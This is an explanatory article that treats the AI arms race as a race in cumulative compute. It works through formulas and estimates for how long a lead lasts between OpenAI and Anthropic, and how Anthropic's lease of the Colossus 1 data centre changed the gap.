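# The AI arms race as a compute race: when a lead lasts and when it is overtaken

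## What is being raced for, and how a lead is measured

An AI arms race is a competition between companies or states to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, and sooner. Commentators apply the phrase to autonomous weapons, to the contest between the United States and China, and to the rivalry among the few leading companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Developers in all these contests train and run AI systems on specialised chips. The largest developers own or rent hundreds of thousands of them, and a developer with more chips can train larger models and try more ideas.

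People therefore often treat the contest as a race in computing capacity, or compute, which is the number of operations a developer's chips perform in a year. Compute is easier to count than intelligence, and with simple arithmetic one can work out when the developer that starts ahead stays ahead, and how a jump in compute, a merger, a pause or the loss of data centres changes the order of finish.

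### A race to a fixed total

In the basic model, two projects compete, and the first whose cumulative operations reach a fixed target wins. A project's cumulative operations are the total its chips have completed so far. An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as a multiplication.

Suppose a project has compute C today, growing at a continuous yearly rate g, and has already completed S operations. After t years its compute is C·e^(gt) and its cumulative operations are

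S + (C/g) · (e^(gt) − 1).

Setting that sum equal to the target T and solving for t gives the time to the finish:

t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g(T − S)/C).

The project with the smaller t wins. If compute triples each year, g = ln 3, or about 1.10, and compute doubles every ln 2 / g years, or 7.6 months. If it grows 2.5 times a year, it doubles every nine months, and if it grows fourfold, it doubles every six months.

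When compute grows this fast, a project that started ten years before its rival gains almost nothing from the early years. If its compute has always tripled yearly, its cumulative operations equal C/g, which is eleven months of work at today's rate. Two thirds of those operations took place in the last twelve months, and eight ninths in the last twenty-four.

### Converting chips into operations

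Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most widely in 2023 and 2024. The research group Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Its *AI Chip Sales* therefore counts one Google TPUv7 chip as about 2.3 H100s.

The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the faster version of the chip, or half that without a shortcut for data with many zeros. Training estimates usually use the lower figure. A chip running at that peak rate for a year, or 31.5 million seconds, would perform about 3 × 10^22 operations.

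No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives 30–50% of peak as the typical utilisation for large runs. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes 40%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises engineers to aim for more than 40%. At 40% utilisation, one H100 completes about 1.25 × 10^22 operations in a year.

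The 40% utilisation figure may be too high for newer hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for training on Nvidia's B300 chips in steady running, and 18% including the slow warm-up after restarts. By rated performance at 16-bit precision, a B300 of the kind used counts as 2.3 H100s. At 18% utilisation it delivers about 405 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 396 trillion for an H100 at 40%. A lead of more than two to one in H100-equivalents can therefore disappear if the follower's utilisation is over twice as high.

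### How fast compute has grown

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that operated between 2019 and early 2025. A trend fitted to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up shows performance growing 2.5 times a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7). More chips and faster chips contributed equally, each by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity and has little data on Google's in-house chips, so it describes the leading known systems better than the field as a whole.

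Since then the largest data centres have grown faster. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024, rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September to about 760,000 in May 2026. New capacity worldwide has grown more slowly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant.

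A single developer's compute can grow faster than the industry's if the developer's share rises. Dean projected 3.4-fold yearly growth for the leading company through 2027, the product of 2.25-fold growth in the world's stock and 1.5-fold growth in the company's share. The first factor was too low for 2025, when the global stock tripled by Epoch AI's estimate. The second cannot continue for long, because a company with 20% of the world's chips whose share grew by half each year would own or rent all of them within four years. A constant g therefore describes a company's growth reasonably well over a few years but poorly over a decade.

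### Three ways to state a lead

A hypothetical leader has 300,000 H100-equivalents and a follower has 100,000. Both have tripled their compute every year until now, and both run at 40% utilisation. Over the next year, growth slows for both, with the leader's compute rising by half and the follower's doubling.

| | At the start | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute (H100-equivalents) | 300,000 | 450,000 |
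| Follower's compute (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Leader's cumulative operations | 3.4 × 10^27 | 8.0 × 10^27 |
| Follower's cumulative operations | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.9 × 10^27 |
| **Compute ratio** | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| **Difference in cumulative operations** | 2.3 × 10^27 | 5.1 × 10^27 |
| **Calendar lag** | 12 months | 13.6 months |

The compute ratio r, which is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, fell over the year. But the gap in completed operations more than doubled because the leader still had more chips running every day. The calendar lag, which is the time since the leader's total of completed operations equalled the follower's current total, also grew. The follower took twelve months to go from 1.1 to 2.9 × 10^27 operations. The leader had made the same increase in a little over ten months, while its compute was still tripling.

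So one newspaper could report that the follower was catching up, and another that it was falling behind, from the same figures. In a race to a fixed target, the calendar lag at the finish is the margin of victory, but the compute ratio is what outsiders can usually estimate. When both projects have always grown at the same steady rate, the lag in years is ln(r)/g, where r is the compute ratio and g is the continuous annual growth rate. A threefold ratio equals a lag of twelve months if compute triples yearly, over fourteen months if it grows 2.5 times, and nine and a half if it quadruples.

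### Why a total of operations

Outsiders cannot observe how close a developer is to a given capability, but they can estimate how many chips it has from power contracts, financial filings and sales figures. Chip counts are some evidence of capability because benchmark scores rise with the operations spent on training. For this reason, Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capability. The EU's AI Act relies on the same link, using a threshold of 10^25 training operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Reaching that threshold would take 800 H100s a year at 40% utilisation. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over ten times the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

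With a fixed target, the lead can also be measured without knowing where the target lies, as long as both projects grow at the same steady rate. If both projects in the example had kept tripling, a target ten times higher would have delayed each of them by 2.1 years and left the leader's twelve-month margin unchanged. The distance to the target affects who wins only if growth rates differ or something breaks the trend.

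One objection to a cumulative compute target is that the legal thresholds apply to the compute used to train a single model. The total in the basic model includes everything a project has ever computed, even failed experiments. The two measures stay in proportion when compute grows smoothly, but not when it changes suddenly. A developer that doubles its chips overnight can start a training run twice as large the next morning, before the new chips have added anything to its total. A cumulative target is therefore slow to reflect a newcomer's jump, and it may favour the incumbent more than the real contest would.

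### Compute and the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tied compute to a direct measure of what AI systems can do. The measure is a model's time horizon, estimated by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a software task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

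Their argument has two steps. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Second, algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments use compute as well. After a transition of some months, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute, and the two steps combine into

growth of time horizon = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute.

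Here ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more training compute, λ is how strongly experiments affect algorithmic progress, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If these stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

To test whether ε is constant, the three researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and only the scale changes. The plot of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. They estimated ε at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon a little less than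 three times as long.

Thirty data points from two families are weak evidence, and the line bends slightly at the top. The paper calls the evidence consistent with the theory but does not treat it as decisive.

They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, models that finish month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the month-long milestone comes seven years later than simple extrapolation of the trend suggests. When they allowed for the bend in the line, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven, so the existence of a delay is more certain than its length. The whole projection also assumes that compute always limits algorithmic progress and the supply of human or AI researchers never does, which they acknowledge is contestable. If AI systems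 that do research can speed up progress without more chips, the proportionality fails.

### What the count of operations leaves out

Algorithms are the largest omission from a raw compute count. From the same data, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of a given amount of training compute by about 3.5 a year (95% interval roughly 2 to 37), so the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls over time. If two developers use the same algorithms, a threefold ratio in training compute gives the leader a time horizon only about 65% longer. That is five months of progress at the 2019–2025 pace, well short of the twelve months implied by the raw count if compute triples yearly. The lead then depends heavily on how quickly the leader's methods reach its rivals.

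Data also matters, because more computing operations bring their full benefit only when the data grows with them. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the largest had the least text per parameter, which may be why the line bent.

Talent is harder to measure than compute. Whitfill and colleagues' main model gives research staff no weight in producing algorithmic progress. In an appendix, they raised that weight to about two thirds, and the forecast barely changed because headcount grows much more slowly than compute. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This suggests that omitting talent does little harm to a forecast of the trend over time, but it is less reassuring for a comparison between two developers, because one may have better researchers.

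Developers also use compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a leader has 1.5 times a follower's compute but uses half of it to serve customers, it has the same amount left for research as a follower that uses a quarter. But revenue from customers pays for more chips, so using compute to serve them this year may make a developer's compute grow faster later.

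Operations per second are a rough measure even of the capacity to serve users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute had grown 2.6 times.

### Is there a finishing line?

The arms races that gave the metaphor its name had no finish line. Britain and Germany competed in building warships from 1897 until war broke out in 1914, and no number of battleships would have ended the race, because each side wanted only to have more than the other. In such a race, a lead matters for as long as it lasts, and the other side can always reverse it.

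A finishing line makes sense for AI if some capability gives its first owner an advantage that rivals who get it later cannot undo. The usual candidate is a system that automates AI research. The basic model assumes that such a threshold exists, but this is an open question.

It also assumes that arriving first is worthwhile. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Katja Grace, 2026) objects that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward speed. Grace's examples are chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, and cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. Developers use the race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and giving up on agreements to slow down, but both justifications require the incentives to be those of a race. Grace's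 earlier Time essay, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of this one may be the AI.

The standard reply, which the 2023 essay discusses, is that if a careful developer holds back, a reckless one will get there first. The strength of this argument depends on how much the careful developer's care reduces the danger, and how much of that care it maintains while racing. If it gives up most of that care, it gains little by winning. Who wins matters a great deal if the danger is small to begin with, or if one developer really is much safer than the other.

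## Two labs with growing compute, OpenAI and Anthropic

The basic model fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than most of their rivals. They sell similar products to overlapping customers, and both rent nearly all of their chips. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres for three consecutive year-ends, and Anthropic disclosed its spending on computing in its 2026 filing for a stock-market flotation. OpenAI had more compute at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's has probably been growing faster.

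### When both grow at the same rate

For a project whose compute has always grown at the rate g, the past operations S equal C/g, and the formula for cumulative operations shortens to

(C/g) · e^(gt),

so the project reaches the target T after

t = (1/g) · ln(gT/C).

When both projects grow at the same rate g, the compute ratio r stays constant. Subtracting the leader's arrival time from the follower's cancels the target and leaves a lag of ln(r)/g, so the leader wins however distant the target is.

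OpenAI is about five years older than Anthropic, but those early years add almost nothing to its lead. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents. If its compute had quadrupled every year until then, its total computation to that date was about 74,000 H100-equivalent-years (one H100-equivalent-year is the work one H100 does in a year). OpenAI's December 2025 fleet could do that much computation in sixteen days.

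### How far ahead OpenAI was

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American labs were using at the end of 2025. The figures cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The last column below converts each median estimate into a lag behind OpenAI, assuming every lab's compute triples yearly.

| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Lag behind OpenAI |
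|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1 month |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 4.2 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6 months |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 11 months |

OpenAI had 1.46 times Anthropic's compute, which put Anthropic 4.2 months behind. The lag would be five months if both labs' compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, and 3.3 months if it quadrupled each year.

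The intervals for the two labs' compute overlap. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that they come from simulations that draw each uncertain input many times, and that some inputs involve guesswork. If OpenAI is at the top of its interval and Anthropic at the bottom, OpenAI has 2.6 times as much compute and Anthropic lags by more than ten months. With the extremes reversed, Anthropic leads by three and a half months. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once. If the errors are independent, a rough 90% range for the lag runs from Anthropic one month ahead to OpenAI nearly nine months ahead, and the probability that OpenAI had more compute is about nine in ten.

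Epoch AI is more confident and describes Anthropic as almost certainly well behind. One reason to agree is that its estimates for the two labs share much of their method. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity and converts it into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. For Anthropic, it starts from 1.4 gigawatts and adjusts for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which probably made up about half the fleet. A mistake about what the companies mean by a gigawatt would push both estimates the same way and leave the ratio between them nearly unchanged.

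The 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's compute. Estimates from Epoch AI give the figure some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that an Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that a second site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held another 200,000 or so. Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

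Cloud bills suggest a longer lag. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for computing in 2025, the same as OpenAI paid in 2024, which would put it a year behind. But a year's bill reflects average capacity over the year, and Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in 2025. It also uses cheaper chips, so the same spending buys more compute. Epoch AI counts the capacity that cloud companies use to sell Claude but leaves out what Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Including Microsoft's share could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's compute and lengthen the lag to six and a half months. Four months is a reasonable central estimate, with more room for error above it than below.

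### When the follower grows faster

Let gL be the leader's growth rate and gF the follower's, with gF the larger. The two fleets are the same size after

ln(r) / (gF − gL) years.

On that day the follower has still completed fewer operations in total, because until then it had fewer chips. To find when the totals match, set (C/g)·e^(gt) for the leader equal to the same expression for the follower and take logarithms. The totals cross later than the fleets by

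ln(gF/gL) / (gF − gL) years.

This extra wait doesn't depend on how far behind the follower started. It lies between 1/gF and 1/gL, so for labs that triple or quadruple their compute each year, it is between nine and eleven months.

Suppose that from December 2025 OpenAI's compute triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Their fleets would be the same size after 1.3 years, in spring 2027, at about 7.5 million H100-equivalents each. Their cumulative operations would match after 2.1 years, in February 2028, when each lab would have completed about 16.6 million H100-equivalent-years, or 2 × 10^29 operations at 40% utilisation. OpenAI would therefore reach a target first only if it required fewer operations than this.

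| Target (million H100-equivalent-years) | OpenAI arrives after | Anthropic arrives after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | OpenAI by 4.8 months |
| 5 | 1.0 years | 1.3 years | OpenAI by 2.7 months |
| 16.6 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | none |
| 50 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | Anthropic by 2.5 months |
| 100 | 3.8 years | 3.4 years | Anthropic by 4.1 months |

For almost ten months, from spring 2027 to February 2028, Anthropic has more chips, but OpenAI has completed more operations in total. If the target lies between 6.8 and 16.6 million H100-equivalent-years, OpenAI reaches it during those months and wins despite having fewer chips.

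The calculation assumes that each lab's compute had always grown at the growth rate assigned to it. Epoch AI's year-end figures imply that both grew faster in 2025, so OpenAI had accumulated about 1.2 million H100-equivalent-years rather than 1.6 million, and Anthropic about 0.7 million rather than 0.86 million. Starting from those totals moves the February 2028 crossing less than three weeks earlier and lowers the threshold to about 15.3 million.

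Future growth rates matter far more. If Anthropic's compute grows 3.5 times a year instead of four, while OpenAI's still triples, the threshold rises to 61 million H100-equivalent-years and the totals cross in spring 2029. If Anthropic's grows fivefold, the threshold is 8 million and the totals cross in mid-2027. Uncertainty about the starting ratio has a similar effect. With growth fixed at three times a year for OpenAI and four for Anthropic, the rough 90% range for the lag means the totals could cross anywhere from mid-2026 to mid-2029.

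### What the figures for 2026 add

Epoch AI's main estimates show both labs' compute more than quadrupling in 2025. OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold from 384,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic's grew 5.7-fold from 209,000. But Epoch AI based Anthropic's 2024 figure on spending and its 2025 figure on power capacity, so some of the growth may come from the change of method. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from spending in both years, the growth was only 3.2-fold.

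Most of the evidence for 2026 is about spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published in November, Josh You (2026) estimated that OpenAI's spending was tripling each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple what it spent in 2025.

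These are the same multiples as in the worked example, but they measure dollars. The date when the fleets match depends only on the difference between the two growth rates, so a change in chip prices moves it only if it affects one lab more than the other. Anthropic may be paying more than before. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* reported that spot prices for computing had risen more than 40% since February, and that Google was renting chips from SpaceX at roughly twice the spot price. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, and Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns of more short-term rentals, which cost more. If Anthropic's price per unit of compute rose 10% a year relative to OpenAI's, the fleets would match at the end of 2027 instead of in the spring.

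Forecasts disagree about whether the gap in power capacity between OpenAI and Anthropic will close or widen. Some third parties expected each lab to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which would mean Anthropic had drawn level within a year. In an April 2026 memo described in Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, OpenAI expected Anthropic to have seven to eight gigawatts by the end of 2027 and called its own expansion "materially ahead and widening". OpenAI planned to have capacity in the "low double digits" of gigawatts by then. If that means 12, OpenAI's capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and Anthropic's by 2.3, and at those rates Anthropic would never catch up.

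OpenAI wrote the memo before Anthropic leased xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, so the memo's figure for Anthropic is probably too low. A chart in an October newsletter by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, these figures imply that Anthropic is growing slightly faster but would need more than eight years to catch up. A difference of a couple of gigawatts in a 2027 forecast is enough to change the result from Anthropic never catching up to Anthropic catching up in the 2030s, or in 2026 on the most favourable forecast.

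Whether Anthropic can keep up its growth depends partly on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic, and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google supporting the rent. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

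Revenue growth has since slowed to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the previous quarter's rate. But Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so contracts it has already signed will determine much of its growth in 2027. OpenAI may be speeding up as well. Its spending surged in the second half of the year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

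In the worked example, the world's supply of chips wouldn't prevent the crossing, but it would limit both labs later. In February 2028 they would together be using about 41 million H100-equivalents. That is a fifth of the world's stock if the stock keeps tripling each year from its level at the end of 2025, or nearly 30% if it grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that if the two labs started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, neither could grow much faster than the chip industry, except by taking capacity from the other.

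### Compute rank and model rank

With compute tripling at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, OpenAI should still have been about four months ahead in mid-November 2026, with 4.2 million H100-equivalent-years completed to Anthropic's 2.9 million. But that month the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

OpenAI had been ahead in September. Its GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. OpenAI's model also set a record in mathematics, while Anthropic's led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Both companies released new versions within the next two months. With releases this frequent, a lead of four months or less can disappear from the rankings when the follower releases last.

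Public rankings also omit models that a lab keeps to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from full release because it considered the cybersecurity risk too great. A lab that withholds its best model ranks lower than its research would justify, and outsiders can't tell how much this affects either company's ranking.

So the November ranking is only mild evidence against the model, and there is also the one-in-ten chance that Anthropic had at least as much compute to begin with. Google DeepMind's position is harder to reconcile with a simple compute race. It was second in compute at the end of 2025, only a month behind OpenAI on the median estimates, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it to be behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps). DeepMind's compute is particularly uncertain, though, because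 Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

### Research compute and customers

The most measurable explanation for Anthropic's position is that it devotes a larger share of its compute to research. Its flotation filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% went on serving paying customers, about 7% on free access to Claude, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. A year earlier, up to 44% went on serving paying customers. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), citing Financial Times reporting from November, also puts the share for paying customers at about a quarter.

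OpenAI, by contrast, has shifted its compute spending toward inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, making inference 31% of the total. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 range from 40%, in an analysis of whether AI companies can become profitable, to about half, in its survey of the five labs. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts show $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue. Those figures suggest a heavier emphasis on research, but both include costs other than compute. There is no measured split for 2026, although an estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast put inference near 50% or higher.

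Applying these shares to the December 2025 fleets leaves the two labs with nearly equal research compute. Half of OpenAI's fleet is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, and 66% of Anthropic's is about 785,000. The ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's falls from 1.46 for whole fleets to 1.11 for research. If both labs' compute triples yearly, Anthropic's lag falls from 4.2 months to a little over one. If research compute instead triples yearly at OpenAI and quadruples at Anthropic, Anthropic's passes OpenAI's in May 2026. Its cumulative research operations pass OpenAI's in early 2027, when each lab has accumulated only 2.9 million H100-equivalent-years of research.

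If OpenAI instead kept 60% for research, the ratio is 1.33, the lag is three months, and Anthropic's research compute doesn't catch up until the end of 2026. The 66% comes from Anthropic's budget for 2026 and may be too high for December 2025. It also includes Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, some of which is unrelated to building the next model. The split therefore explains between a quarter and three quarters of the gap in compute, depending mainly on how much of its compute OpenAI keeps for research.

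Anthropic can afford this division because its customers pay well for the compute they use. Its revenue per dollar of compute spending rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, serves around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing. But Anthropic tells investors that customers want more than its available compute can supply, so it still gives up some revenue by using compute for research. The lab that puts more of its fleet into research now has the advantage if the target is close, but the lab that sells more and grows faster may have it if the target is distant.

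Even research compute only loosely predicts the quality of a single model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, like OpenAI, spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. The value of experiments depends on which ones the researchers choose. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both passed that level in 2025, so each has enough chips for one very large run, and the better model may come from the lab that made better use of its experiments.

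### How much better the methods would have to be

If the division between research and customers explained nothing, Anthropic's algorithms would have to get 46% more out of each operation to cancel OpenAI's advantage in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 46% gain takes less than four months. An advantage of that size is quite possible between two companies that keep their methods secret, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

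METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026, and found that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted the causes of the speed-up, saying that rivals could copy them.

AI systems are probably part of the cause. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from 1% in March, and that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If the agents' work speeds up the lab's growth, a constant g no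 longer describes that growth.

OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents. Epoch AI estimates that this use, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. If agents speed up both labs equally, both progress faster but their order stays the same, so agents can explain Anthropic's lead only if Anthropic gained more from them or gained it sooner. METR studied only Anthropic, and there is no comparable review of OpenAI to settle the question.

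## A sudden jump in compute, as when Anthropic leased Colossus 1

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent every chip in Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, and now runs the business as SpaceXAI. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the lease covered more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, all available within the month.

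Anthropic was short of chips because it had underestimated demand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for 80-fold growth, as The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reported. Customers were complaining of outages and usage limits. On the day it announced the lease, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for most paying subscribers.

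Leasing Colossus 1 gave Anthropic computing power sooner than any new building could have. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* shows that even xAI, which was proud of its speed, took a little over four months from the start of construction in April 2024 to get the first 100,000 H100-equivalents running. By 2026 the site held 276,000, and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using them by 1 June, less than four weeks after the announcement.

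### When a jump changes the winner

Suppose that a follower multiplies its compute overnight by a step factor k, and that both projects grow at the same rate g before and after. Let C be the follower's compute just before the jump, and rC the leader's. After t more years, the follower has completed

(C/g) · (k·e^(gt) − (k − 1))

operations in total, and the leader has completed (C/g) · r·e^(gt). The follower's formula subtracts k − 1 because the new chips did none of its earlier work.

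Without the jump, the follower would reach the target T after (1/g) · ln(gT/C) years. With it, the wait is

(1/g) · ln[(gT/C + k − 1)/k].

When the target is distant, k − 1 is negligible next to gT/C, and the time saved approaches ln(k)/g, the most a jump can save. A jump saves less when the target is close, because the new chips have little time to run.

The follower wins if it has the larger total on the day the leader would finish, which requires (k − r)·e^(gt) to exceed k − 1. No date satisfies this unless k is greater than r, meaning that the follower has more chips than the leader once it has jumped. If it does, the jump must still come at least

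(1/g) · ln[(k − 1)/(k − r)]

years before the leader would finish.

The table applies this to the ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's at the end of 2025, which was 1.46 (1.465 before rounding), with both companies tripling their compute each year.

| Step factor k | Most time saved | Deadline before the leader's finish | Follower's largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.4 months | none is early enough | – |
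| 1.5 | 4.4 months | 29 months | 0.3 months |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 6.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 2.9 months | 7.8 months |
| 5 | 17.6 months | 1.3 months | 13.4 months |

Doubling its compute would immediately give Anthropic more chips than OpenAI, but Anthropic would need 6.8 months to make up its shortfall in completed operations. If OpenAI were three months from the target on the day of the jump, it would still win by 1.2 months, but if it were two years away, Anthropic would win by 2.6 months. If the jump multiplied Anthropic's compute by only 1.5 (k = 1.5), Anthropic would have barely more chips than OpenAI and would need almost two and a half years to make up the shortfall.

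If the capability came from a single large training run instead of cumulative compute, the follower would need only enough time to finish a run of that size.

### How large a jump was Colossus 1?

Nobody has published the size of Anthropic's fleet on 1 June 2026, so k has to be estimated. If the fleet tripled yearly from its December level of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, it had reached about 1.88 million by then, and adding another 276,000 makes k about 1.15. If it was quadrupling yearly, it had reached 2.12 million, and k was 1.13. If the fleet triples yearly afterwards, such a jump saves at most six to seven weeks.

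A company that has 1.88 million H100-equivalents and triples its compute every year adds about 170,000 a month even without a lease like this one. The lease gave Anthropic roughly seven weeks of ordinary growth at once.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the December figure puts k between 1.10 and 1.21 and the saving between four and a half and nine weeks. Power figures give a similar result. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reported OpenAI's estimate that Anthropic would go from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 3 or 4 a year later. On that path, Anthropic would have about 2 gigawatts in June 2026, and Colossus 1's 340 megawatts would add 16–18%.

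None of these values comes near 1.46. After the lease, OpenAI still had about 1.28 times Anthropic's compute, and its eventual lead shrank from 4.2 months to 2.7. To overturn the ratio that day, Anthropic would have needed more than 870,000 extra H100-equivalents, the equivalent of more than three data centres the size of Colossus 1.

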